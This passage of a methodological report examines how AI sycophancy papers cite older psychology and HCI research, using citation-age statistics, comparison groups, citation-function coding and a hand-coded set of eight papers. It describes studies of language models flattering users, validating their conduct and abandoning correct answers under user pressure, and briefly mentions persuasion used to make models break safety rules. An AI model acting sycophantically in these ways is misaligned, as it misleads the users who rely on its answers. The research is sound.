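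Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, found a wider decline. They sampled 1% of the OpenAlex papers in each of 20 fields from 1980 to 2023. The decline from an earlier peak was 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% across the fields. The paper describes these figures in one place as changes in the share of references older than ten years and in another as changes in mean citation age. In psychology and sociology, the decline began only around 2020. Both studies found that AI research changed most, but they differ on whether other fields changed at all, perhaps partly because arXiv has little psychology and almost none of the humanities.

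They also disagree about the cause. When a field grows quickly, most of its literature is recent, so even authors with no preference for new work will cite mostly new work. Wahle and colleagues tried to rule this out by dividing mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year, and still found a decline. But this adjustment lowers the figure as the field grows, when it should raise it. If the mean age stays at 10 years while the number of papers published per year grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the adjusted figure falls by 25%.

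A rough calculation suggests that a field's growth greatly lowers the average age of its references. If a literature has long grown at a continuous rate *g* and authors pick references from it at random, the mean age is about 1/*g* years. The AI preprints in the arXiv study grew from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022, so *g* is about 0.28 and the expected mean age is about 3.6 years. The actual mean age in 2022 was 6 to 8 years, depending on the subfield. The calculation exaggerates the effect because AI papers also cite slower-growing fields and researchers have become more likely to post on arXiv. Even so, citing mostly recent work doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are indifferent to older work.

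Results also depend heavily on the data. Singh and colleagues found a mean citation age of 6.0 years in NLP, while *Citation Amnesia* found 9.4 years, using papers selected by OpenAlex's topic labels rather than from the ACL Anthology. Comparing a sample of safety papers with either number would be misleading unless the sample was selected and measured in the same way.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) provides the closest comparison by topic. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and are one suspected source of sycophancy. Papers on reward models from 2025 cited works that were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics, an older topic. About 62% of the references in the reward model papers were less than two years old. If a sycophancy paper with 50 references followed the same pattern,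 about 19 of them would be at least two years old, including any to older machine learning research.

It helps to also calculate psychology's share of the references from before 2021. Suppose a 2025 paper has 50 references, 10 of them from before 2021, and its only 3 psychology references are among those 10. Psychology makes up 6% of the whole list but 30% of the older part. The paper cites little older work, but the older work it does cite doesn't favour computer science.

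None of these measures shows whether a paper cites enough earlier work. Singh and colleagues define citational amnesia as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past, but they say they cannot measure it directly because deciding what is enough, relevant and good requires expert judgment. They measure only how much old work a field cites, and they do not think authors should cite a work merely because it is old.

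### Building a fair comparison group

Published averages come from different years and databases, so a set of matched comparison papers is a better baseline. For each safety paper, the researcher picks one or more papers on another topic from the same year and the same conference or journal, with a reference list of similar length, say within 20%. The researcher then retrieves both sets of references with the same procedure, so database errors affect them about equally.

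Each of the three criteria removes a difference unrelated to AI safety. Citation ages change from year to year, so a 2018 paper is a poor comparison for a 2025 one. Journals cite older work than conferences do. Longer reference lists are more likely to include psychology. If each reference independently had a 2.6% chance of being to psychology, 41% of papers with 20 references would cite at least one psychology work, compared with 73% of papers with 50 references and 93% of papers with 100. The true percentages would be lower because papers that cite one psychologist often cite several.

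Industry involvement may be worth adding as a fourth criterion, because some of the best-known sycophancy papers came from AI companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers cite more recent work, and more industry-funded work, than unfunded papers do. *Citation Amnesia* reports mean citation ages of 5 to 7 years for a handful of companies and up to about 12 years for universities.

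Matching papers on too many criteria can hide the difference being measured. If safety papers cite little psychology because few psychologists write them, comparing only papers whose authors come from the same departments would make the difference disappear. Matching on reference list length carries some of the same risk, because discussing older literature makes the list longer. The comparison is therefore worth running with and without matching on length.

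The topic of the comparison papers matters most. Sycophancy papers would probably cite more research on flattery than image recognition papers do, but this would show very little, because image recognition papers have no reason to discuss flattery. Papers from outside AI safety on how people trust or respond to chatbots make a stricter comparison. They have similar reasons to draw on psychology, so they show whether safety papers cite less of it. A general machine learning group is still useful for checking whether safety papers follow the habits of their wider field.

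### Testing whether a difference is chance

In a hypothetical sample of 40 safety papers, each paired with one comparison paper, three safety papers and nine comparison papers cite a work on the target list. These 12 papers all come from different pairs. The comparison papers cite the earlier research three times as often, but with numbers this small, the difference might be due to chance.

A random-reassignment test checks whether chance could explain the difference in citations between safety papers and the papers they are paired with. If being a safety paper made no difference, either paper in a pair could equally well carry the label "safety". So the researcher tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the two labels on heads, counts how many papers labelled "safety" now cite a target work, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often chance alone produces a difference as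 large as the real one.

In this example, the 28 pairs in which neither paper cites a target work never affect the count, and each of the other 12 is equivalent to a coin toss. The probability that three or fewer of the 12 citing papers end up with the label "safety" is exactly 299/4,096, or about 7%. Counting equally large differences in the opposite direction doubles that to about 15%, so by the usual 5% standard, the test would not rule out chance. Forty pairs are too few to settle whether safety papers cite as much as the others.

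The uncertainty is just as large without a comparison group. Three papers out of 40 is 7.5%, but another 40 papers from the same field might easily include one or six. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 of 40 papers, the interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −0.7% to 15.7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

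| Papers citing a target work | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| 30 of 400 | 7.5% | 5.3% to 10.5% |

Even if none of the 40 papers cited a target work, the true rate could be almost 9%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 40 papers are a random sample of the field, which a hand-picked list is not, and that they are independent. A team that writes five papers on sycophancy will probably reuse many references, so those papers provide less information than five from different teams.

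### When language models choose the references

Authors increasingly use language models to find and select literature, which could change reference lists in ways that have little to do with what the authors know. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which papers the models tend to cite when every candidate is real. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In each trial, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of 30 of these papers, picked at random, and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most 10. They replaced the authors' names with invented ones, reassigned the publication years at random, and hid the venues and citation counts.

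Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each completed 120 trials. For a baseline, the researchers kept each trial's 30 papers and the number cited, but picked which papers to cite at random. The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of all citations when the models chose, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared in about 30 trials. Random choice left almost none uncited. The models largely preferred the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same one.

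Eight experts did the same selection task for 53 of the trials, and their combined choices were about as even as random ones. One person did 41 of those trials, and different people's tastes can cancel out when their choices are combined, which weakens the comparison. The experts also only picked papers, while the models wrote text, but the models' preferences remained when Alemohammad and colleagues had them pick papers without writing.

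The preferences followed the content of the papers. When the researchers paired the titles and abstracts with different names and years, the citations followed the titles and abstracts. Rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. The models tended to cite papers on core methods and theory over applied work. If the same tendency held in AI safety, a model might cite a paper on training methods over an experiment on how office workers react to praise. But the study included only one technical topic and no psychology, so this is a guess. The preferences also appeared only when the number of citations was limited. Without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones.

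In practice, a model's tendency to cite famous work may matter more, because citation counts are visible. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked ten models for references and checked which ones existed. The references that existed had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, while typical works in the same fields had 50 to 100. Evidence on age is mixed. Experiments by Algaba and colleagues, summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), found that models tend to cite recent work as well as highly cited work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that most of the models it tested cite older papers than human authors do, especially when contrasting a paper with earlier work. For those contrasts, the gap was 1.6 to 3.1 years in the four models that clearly differed from human authors.

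However, the references that models suggest can differ from those that authors publish. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed preprint authors before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing, and compared them with authors whose abstracts never did. Authors who adopted the tools became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about 0.4 years more recent and, if anything, slightly less cited. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with a model's help cite more references on a wider range of topics, though it warns that some of the added references may be only weakly relevant.

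These results don't support the claim that AI tools shrink every reference list to the same classics. But Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before tools that search the literature on their own became common, and exclude papers from core AI fields. Authors who adopt AI tools may also have cited differently before adopting them. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports such a link.

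The most likely distortion in a count of safety papers' citations is that famous older works appear in more reference lists without anyone having read them. A language model asked for precedents for sycophancy is likely to suggest Asch's conformity experiments, but less likely to suggest Mishra's 2006 experiment on praise from computers. Reporting citations of famous and obscure works separately would help detect this distortion. If citations of Asch rise after 2023 but citations of the lesser-known experiments do not, the rise is weak evidence that safety researchers are reading more psychology. Comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release would be a more direct check, but almost all research on sycophancy in language models came after it. The comparison group therefore has to come from the same years as the safety papers, when its authors had the same tools.

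## Telling a passing mention from real use

A reference list shows which works a paper cites, but not why. Authors may cite a work because they borrowed its method, disagree with it, or expect reviewers to look for it. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of studies published between 2006 and 2018, reports that scholars cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons. It gives "perfunctory" as an example of a possible category of citation.

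Two papers on sycophancy might both cite Jones's *Ingratiation*. The first might cite it with four other books to support the remark that people flatter each other in many settings. The second might follow Jones in treating compliments and agreement as the same kind of tactic, and therefore test a language model for both. Only the second paper's argument depends on the citation, because without it the paper would need a new justification for its test.

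### Sorting citations by function

*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) presents a scheme that classifies each citation as *essential* for understanding the paper's contribution or as only *positioning* the paper in a wider context. The scheme also assigns each citation one of seven functions. Some earlier schemes had twenty or more categories, some of which were too rare to identify reliably or required detailed knowledge of the field.

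Two trained annotators labelled all 1,436 citations in 52 randomly chosen NLP papers, and the team then settled the disagreements. To get more examples of the rarer functions, the team added 533 citations found by searching for telltale words such as "future". The table shows the results for all 1,969 citations.

| Function | What the citation does | Citations | Share essential |
|---|---|---|---|
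| Background | Gives relevant information about the subject | 1,021 | 0% |
| Uses | Takes data, methods or other material from the work | 365 | 98% |
| Compares or contrasts | Points out a similarity or difference | 344 | 23% |
| Motivation | Shows why the data, goals or methods are needed | 98 | 7% |
| Future | Names the work as a direction for later research | 68 | 0% |
| Continuation | Builds on earlier work by the same authors | 51 | 90% |
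| Extends | Develops the work's data or methods further | 22 | 95% |

Background citations make up 52% of this collection, and probably more of the citations in an ordinary paper, because the citations added to the collection more often served other functions. About 26% of all the citations are essential. If safety papers cited psychology in the same way, roughly three in four of those citations would only place the paper in relation to earlier work. The share could be higher, since most of the annotated citations were from NLP papers to other NLP papers, whose methods they can easily use.

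Jurgens and colleagues then trained a program to assign the labels, using clues such as the section a citation appears in, the words around it and how often the paper cites the same work. The program chose the right function for about 59% of citations, compared with 33% for labelling everything as background. Of the citations it marked as essential, 68% were essential (its *precision*), and it found 56% of all the essential citations (its *recall*).

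If 26 of 100 citations were essential, such a program would mark about 21 as essential. Of those, 15 would be correct, and it would miss the other 11 essential citations. The total is fairly close only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. As with matching references, false positives matter more when real cases are rare. If only 5 of the 100 were essential and the error rates stayed the same, the program would mark about 11, of which only 3 would be correct. Real use of old psychology in safety papers could well be this rare, and the program would then count more than twice as many cases as there are.

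Other programs had similar trouble. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) reports that several earlier ones scored between 51% and 65% on measures that combine precision and recall.

The sentence containing a citation often doesn't show how the paper uses the cited work. In an example from Jurgens and colleagues, a sentence describes ImageNet as a large, widely used image database and cites its source. On its own, the sentence reads like background. But according to the sentence before it, the paper's new dataset links German nouns to ImageNet, so the paper is using the cited work. *Neural Multi-Task Learning for Citation Function and Provenance* (2018) therefore defines a citation's context as the sentence containing it and the sentences on either side. Even that can be too little if a paper introduces a questionnaire in its first section and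 uses it in its fourth.

Researchers still use these categories. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes an AI tool for checking citations, uses a six-category scheme that Jurgens and colleagues published in 2018. The boundaries between categories remain unclear, however. According to *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), a citation labelled "compare or contrast" may be a criticism of the work or a neutral benchmark, and two widely used schemes do not record whether the citing authors approve of the work. Approval matters little for this report, because if a safety paper argues at length that a flattery experiment does not apply to chatbots, that experiment has still shaped the paper's conclusions.

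### How many language model papers cite psychology

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, provide the largest body of evidence on how research on language models cites psychology. They began with 25,843 papers from seven leading venues for machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 3,962 had "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They retrieved the references of these 3,962 papers from Semantic Scholar and found that 1,006 of the papers, or about 25%, cited at least one work that Semantic Scholar classed as psychology but not as computer science. Together, the 1,006 papers cited 2,544 such works.

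That is much lower than the 73% calculated earlier for papers with 50 references. The difference is probably due partly to psychology citations clustering in certain papers and partly to the rule that excluded anything also classed as computer science.

The rule can exclude much HCI research, as can a count based on OpenAlex's field labels. Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment and the 1999 study of automation bias both appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. If Semantic Scholar classes such a study as computer science, or as both computer science and psychology, a paper that cites it and no other psychology isn't counted in the 25%.

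Jiang and colleagues also left out HCI conferences and journals, because of "methodological differences". They suggest this may help explain why the papers they studied rarely cited educational or clinical psychology. Researchers who work with students or patients often publish in HCI venues. Researchers who study trust in machines probably do too, so the sample likely lacks many of the overreliance papers that draw most on human factors.

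The number of psychology citations grew from about March 2023, then more slowly in the second half of 2024. Jiang and colleagues speculate that by then the field had absorbed most of the core psychology. But they measured total citations while research on language models was growing quickly, so the rise does not show that a typical paper began citing more psychology.

### Citations that carry no psychological finding

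Four of the ten psychology works that these papers cited most supply tools for measurement. Joseph Fleiss's 1971 article on agreement among many raters and Jacob Cohen's 1960 article on agreement between two each introduced a version of *kappa*, a statistic for how much people agree, beyond what chance would produce, when they sort items into categories. The other two are Charles Spearman's article on correlation and Rensis Likert's on rating scales.

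A team that asks three people to label chatbot replies often reports Fleiss's kappa and cites Fleiss's 1971 article. In the scheme of Jurgens and colleagues, this citation has the function "uses" and probably counts as essential, but it adds no finding about how people think or behave to the paper. Judging whether a paper engages with psychology therefore requires knowing what the cited work contributed as well as the citation's function.

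Three of the other six works are about *theory of mind*, the ability to recognise that others have their own beliefs and intentions. The rest cover errors in human judgment, a classification of learning goals, and how neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier. None of the ten is about flattery, persuasion or trust in machines.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often the papers drew on particular theories. Psychologists helped them compile a list of 96 popular theories and frameworks. The language model GPT-4.1 then read the title and abstract of each cited psychology work and judged which theories it involved. They counted every paper that cited the work towards those theories. Dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, came first with 434 citations, followed by theory of mind with 309.

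This method can count a paper as citing a theory that its authors never considered. Jiang and colleagues associate Fleiss's and Cohen's articles with classical test theory, which treats a test score as a true score plus an error. A paper that cites either article only to report a kappa value can therefore be among the 145 citations of that theory. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that few of the papers they surveyed model the error as the theory requires.

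The results on persuasion are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues discuss a paper that used emotional appeals and appeals to authority to get language models to break their own safety rules. They present it as an application of usage-based models of language, which explain how people learn a language by using it, although persuasion research seems a more obvious source. Elsewhere, they list the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion, as underexplored in research on language models. According to this theory, people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility or attractiveness. The theory would be useful for studying manipulation, but the judgment that researchers have neglected it came from experts asked to suggest underexplored theories, not from a citation count.

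### Four ways to misapply a cited theory

A paper can also build on earlier work while misrepresenting it. To see how language model researchers use what they cite, Jiang and colleagues read the papers that cited research on theory of mind and identified four kinds of misapplication.

One mistake is to stretch a concept too far. In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The Ice Cream Van test is harder, because the child has to work out what one person believes about another person's belief. Psychologists distinguish the two, but some papers treat them as equivalent tests of whether a language model has a theory of mind. Others cite research on recognising emotions as if it concerned beliefs.

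Some papers cite only the best-known studies, often a 1978 article on chimpanzees and a 1985 study of autistic children. For a paper on how a model's abilities develop during training, Jiang and colleagues recommend a 2004 study by Henry Wellman and David Liu, who designed a series of tasks that children learn to solve in stages. This is a judgment about which study fits best, so citing the older ones is not necessarily an error.

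Other papers misrepresent the findings they cite. For example, some use experiments that tracked where children look to support the idea that language models have an implicit theory of mind. They don't mention that psychologists disagree about whether the children's gaze shows an understanding of what others believe or just simple habits of attention.

The last kind is relying on other AI papers' accounts of the psychology. Researchers may know the 1985 autism study only from a language model paper's short summary, which leaves out the study's controls and participants. If that summary is wrong, later papers repeat the mistake.

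The last two kinds of misapplication affect citation counts in opposite ways. A paper that misreads an experiment and builds a test on the misreading counts as using psychology. A paper that takes a sound idea from psychology second-hand, and cites only the AI paper that the idea came from, counts as citing no psychology. Jiang and colleagues do not report how common each kind is, so their examples show that these errors occur but not that most citations of psychology are faulty.

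### Scoring engagement instead of counting citations

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* classifies safety and ethics papers by scores instead of citation counts. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each of the 3,555 papers two scores from 1 to 4, using the full text where they could obtain it.

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
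| 1 | Never addresses the other field | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Includes topics or techniques from both, but only in passing or as methods |
| 3 | Discusses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields, at length | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes those positions or that tension its central topic | Builds a framework, method or proposal that serves both fields |

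They chose a four-point scale because it has no middle value for the model to fall back on when uncertain. They also asked the model to provide up to three quotations from the paper, explain its scores briefly, and indicate whether the paper referred to the other field at all.

Papers were classed as disengaged if they scored below 3 on both scales, and 95.4% did. This group includes papers that ignore the other field and papers that cite it in passing. About 60% of safety papers never referred to AI ethics, and 75% of ethics papers never referred to AI safety. Of the safety papers that did refer to ethics, about 87% still counted as disengaged. A study that only checked for references would have found some contact with ethics in about 40% of safety papers, but by these scores only about 5% substantially engaged with ethics or integrated it.

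The scores still cannot separate passing mention from use as defined here. The model was instructed not to count borrowing the other field's concepts or methods as engagement unless the paper also addresses that field's positions. Suppose a safety paper uses a fairness measure from AI ethics in every experiment but never discusses AI ethics as a field. It would score 1 for engagement and probably 2 for integration, so it would count as disengaged even though its results depend on the measure. Similarly, a sycophancy paper can build on a flattery experiment without discussing psychology as a discipline.

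### Why the later agreement figures are not independent

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They included all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, plus 100 disengaged papers picked at random. To measure agreement, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of papers and chance alone would produce 65%, kappa is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

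At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The two researchers then reviewed the papers where their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own score if they found the model's explanation convincing. Afterwards, kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which they describe as substantial agreement.

The first pair of figures better shows how often a person and the model reach the same score separately, and it shows only moderate agreement. The second pair is not an independent check, because the model's reasoning had already influenced the human scores. The researchers revisited only the papers where their scores differed from the model's, so agreement rose each time they adopted its score. Some of the changes were surely improvements, since a model can flag a passage that a tired reader misses. But research on automation bias suggests that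 people also accept wrong advice from a machine that is usually right.

The check is also more informative about the rare categories than about the large one. It included 100 papers that the model had labeled disengaged, about 3% of that group. Even if all 100 labels had been correct, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate would extend to 3.7%, or about 125 papers. Reclassifying that many would nearly double the number of papers outside the disengaged group, though about 92% of the collection would still be disengaged. The finding that most papers do not engage with the other field is therefore much more secure than the exact number that do.

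Neither study shows whether safety papers cite the earlier literatures. Jiang and colleagues cover language model papers in general, not just safety papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh look only for engagement with AI ethics, not HCI or psychology. Their study overlaps somewhat with this question, because they list sycophancy as a risk that safety researchers study, and misplaced trust in AI systems and ways to reduce automation bias under AI ethics. But a safety paper could cite decades of human factors research on trust without referring to AI ethics.

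### A three-way code for reading by hand

For a small set of safety papers, a reader can give each paper one of three codes for each earlier literature, instead of using seven functions or two four-point scales.

| Code | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The paper cites no work on the target list from that literature | A paper defines sycophancy using only recent AI papers |
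| Passing mention | The paper cites a work, but deleting the citation would change nothing it defines, measures or concludes | "People have long studied flattery", followed by four citations |
| Use | The content of a cited work shapes a definition, hypothesis, measure or interpretation | A paper predicts that users will like insincere praise because of Fogg and Nass's results |

The reader finds every citation of a target work in the paper, reads at least the sentences before and after it, and follows any later discussion of the work. If a paper cites one work in passing and uses another from the same literature, the reader codes that literature as "use". Each literature needs its own code because a paper might take its trust questionnaire from human factors and still cite nothing on flattery.

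The citation functions defined by Jurgens and colleagues help with most decisions. Background and future citations are normally passing mentions, while citations that use or extend a work normally count as use. Comparisons and motivations require more thought. "Our results resemble those of Fogg and Nass" is a passing mention if the paper doesn't discuss the resemblance further, but it is use if the authors rely on the resemblance to explain why people prefer a flattering chatbot. A citation that supports the claim that a topic is important is a passing mention, but a citation to the source of the hypothesis being tested is use.

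The target list contains only works on flattery, persuasion and trust in machines, so citing a statistical tool does not affect how a paper is coded. A paper that cites Cohen's kappa and no other psychology, for example, is coded "absent". Rehani and colleagues' paper is coded "use" because it adopts a questionnaire on trust in automation.

If a paper relies on a misreading of an experiment, the code is still "use", and the reader records the error separately. If a paper may have taken an idea from psychology second-hand, through a recent AI paper that it cites, the code is "absent", and the reader notes the possible route.

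Telling a passing mention from real use takes judgment. For each decision, the reader should copy out the sentence it rests on and state which definition, hypothesis, measure or interpretation the cited work shaped, if any, so that others can dispute it. If a second person codes the same papers, the two should calculate their agreement before they compare reasons.

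## What sycophancy papers cite

For this report, one reader applied the three codes to a small set of papers on sycophancy. The reader chose the papers for influence and variety, not at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate a rate for the field. No second reader checked the coding.

The set has eight papers, four of which have already been mentioned: those by Perez and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues, and the experiments on personal conflicts that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science*. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Malmqvist, 2024) surveys the topic. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test of how models answer people who ask for personal advice. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind. The newest, *Claim Framing as a Driver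 of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), compares ways a user can state an opinion.

One clear case is enough to code a literature as "use", but coding it as "absent" requires checking the paper's whole reference list. The reader checked the lists of five papers, except for the last few entries in Wei and colleagues' list. BASIL has a code only for flattery research, and its discussion of ingratiation is enough to support that code. The table has no rows for the papers by Perez and colleagues and by Cheng, Lee and colleagues because the reader did not go through their lists.

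| Paper | Flattery and conformity | Other four groups | Relevant or nearest works cited | Fogg and Nass (1997) or Jones (1964) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Absent | None | Neither |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Absent | A 2020 article on the quality of crowd-workers' data | Neither |
| Malmqvist, 2024 | Absent | Absent | None | Neither |
| Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025 | Use, if research on "face" counts | Absent | Goffman (1955); Brown and Levinson (1987) | Neither |
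| Atwell and colleagues, 2025 | Use | Not coded | Burnstein, on ingratiation | Neither named in the discussion of ingratiation |
| Seo and colleagues, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Two 2025 papers on conformity in language models | Neither |

The other four groups are survey response bias, computers as social actors, automation bias and persuasive technology. None of the five complete lists contains Jones's *Ingratiation* or Fogg and Nass's experiment, in which people responded to a computer's flattery much as they did to its sincere praise. Five lists are weak evidence about other papers. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of papers citing either work would be 0% to 43%.

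### Four lists without the earlier research

Wei and colleagues cite about 55 works. Only three are from before 2015, and they are about getting computers to classify questions or the sentiment of a text. The rest are mostly papers on language models, training methods and data sets.

That list fits what the paper does. To make models less sycophantic, Wei and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public data sets into true or false claims. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained models to give the right answer either way. They left out claims that a model could not already judge, because it could only learn to guess on those. After training, the models repeated the user's opinion up to 10.0% less often on questions with no right answer. All but the smallest model also rejected plainly wrong sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed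 them, while the smallest began to agree with every wrong sum.

Research on human flattery might have changed how Wei and colleagues interpreted sycophancy, though not how this training works. They write that a sycophantic model gives the user's preferred answer "in order to look favorable". In their test with sums, however, the user claims to be a professor of mathematics, so a model that agrees might be treating the user's answer as expert evidence. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard similarly distinguished conforming to meet others' expectations from conforming because others might be right. Running the test without the professor's title would have helped to separate the two explanations. Deference to expertise is a limited explanation, though, since one of the sums was 1 + 1 = 956446, which no amount of expertise makes plausible.

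Sharma and colleagues come slightly closer to the earlier literatures. To support the remark that human raters make mistakes when short of time, they cite a 2020 article by Michael Chmielewski and Sarah Kucker in a social psychology journal. That article is about the quality of data from crowd-workers, not flattery or the tendency to agree. The paper also cites a 2022 article on annotation errors from the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, which had published Fogg and Nass's experiment 25 years earlier. Its oldest reference, from 1983, is about statistics. An automated search for psychology journals, HCI journals or old references would therefore find all three in this paper, although the paper cites nothing from the five groups.

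Malmqvist's survey has only 19 references, 18 of them from 2023 or 2024. The other is a 2020 online collection called "entity-related-papers", which Malmqvist cites in a sentence about ethics. Some entries also don't match the text. For example, Malmqvist credits Stiennon and colleagues with a result on reward hacking, but the reference number beside their name is for a paper by Lu and colleagues.

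The missing research matters more here than in Wei and colleagues' paper, because Malmqvist makes several claims about people, including that flattery is especially common in online text and that sycophancy erodes trust as users discover false or inconsistent answers. Malmqvist cites no study of people for either claim. Human factors researchers have studied for decades how trust changes after a machine makes an error, and their work could have supported or qualified the second claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, at least in the short term, people trusted a sycophantic model more than one that challenged them. However, their participants were not catching the model in factual errors, so both effects could be real.

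The most recent reference list is similar to the oldest one. Seo and colleagues cite 27 works, 25 of them from 2022 or later. The other two are data sets of questions from 2017. Yet the paper is about how the wording of an opinion affects its influence, which persuasion researchers have studied in people since the mid-twentieth century.

Seo and colleagues gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, either alone or with a user's correct or incorrect opinion. They worded each opinion in 21 ways, varying, for example, the user's confidence or who supposedly held the opinion. Their *sycophancy rate* is the share of questions a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. Averaged over nine topics, it was about 20%. The wording with the largest effect presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model, as in "We think the answer is X. What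 do we think the answer is?" When a wrong opinion was worded this way, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next strongest type, an opinion from an unnamed expert, lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may lead a model to continue a scenario instead of answering the question.

Seo and colleagues call this dimension of wording "unity". The psychologist Robert Cialdini used the same word in 2016 for the influence that comes from a shared identity, when he added it to his well-known principles of persuasion. They do not cite him. They say that research on first-person wording and on how language models protect a user's social identity inspired the category, so the shared name may be a coincidence.

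The same paper's only citations on conformity are to studies of language models. Its "social pressure" condition adds the sentence "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", and Seo and colleagues say that it extends work on group conformity. Asch's participants, by contrast, faced a group that had unanimously given the wrong answer. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between their two levels of social pressure. That result is evidence of how models respond to a user's plea, but it doesn't show that they would resist a unanimous group.

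### A measure built on face

The ELEPHANT paper defines sycophancy using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of *face*, which he described in a 1955 article as the positive image of themselves that people try to maintain when they deal with others. In their 1987 book on politeness, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided face into *positive face*, the wish for approval, and *negative face*, the wish to act freely and not be imposed on.

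Cheng, Yu and colleagues define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much, and they derive five behaviours from this definition. Two protect positive face: validating the user's emotions and endorsing conduct that other people judge wrong. Three protect negative face: using hedged language, making suggestions that leave the user's situation unchanged, and accepting questionable assumptions in the question.

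The researchers compared eight models with people to judge how much sycophancy is too much. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% of human answers taken from online forums and advice columns. The models used indirect language in 87% of answers, compared with 20% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The models did not blame the person asking in an average of 42% of the cases where the forum had.

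The citations to Goffman and to Brown and Levinson easily pass the test for use, because without the idea of negative face there would be little reason to count hedged advice as a form of sycophancy. The idea also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in an earlier study, which tested whether models gave way to a user's rebuttal.

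A broad concept also has drawbacks. Hedging may be a sensible response to a stranger's account of a relationship, and the researchers acknowledge that confident advice can backfire when it is wrong. They also depart from their source, Brown and Levinson, by treating the avoidance of correction as a way to protect negative face. Brown and Levinson classed disagreement and criticism as threats to positive face, and orders and advice as threats to negative face. This difference does not affect the individual scores, because each behaviour has its own, but it is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from the grouping.

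Cheng, Yu and colleagues cite at least 14 works from before 2021 in psychology, sociology, communication or linguistics. One criticizes face theory as too Western and individualistic, which they accept as a limitation. They also cite research on *moral credentials*, which suggests that people who feel they have shown themselves to be good may then allow themselves to behave worse. They propose testing whether undeserved approval from a chatbot has that effect.

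However, none of these 14 works is a study of flattery as a tactic, conformity, or how people respond to computers. The paper collects definitions of "sycophancy" from nine works on AI, the oldest of which is Cotra's 2021 blog post, and also mentions a dictionary.

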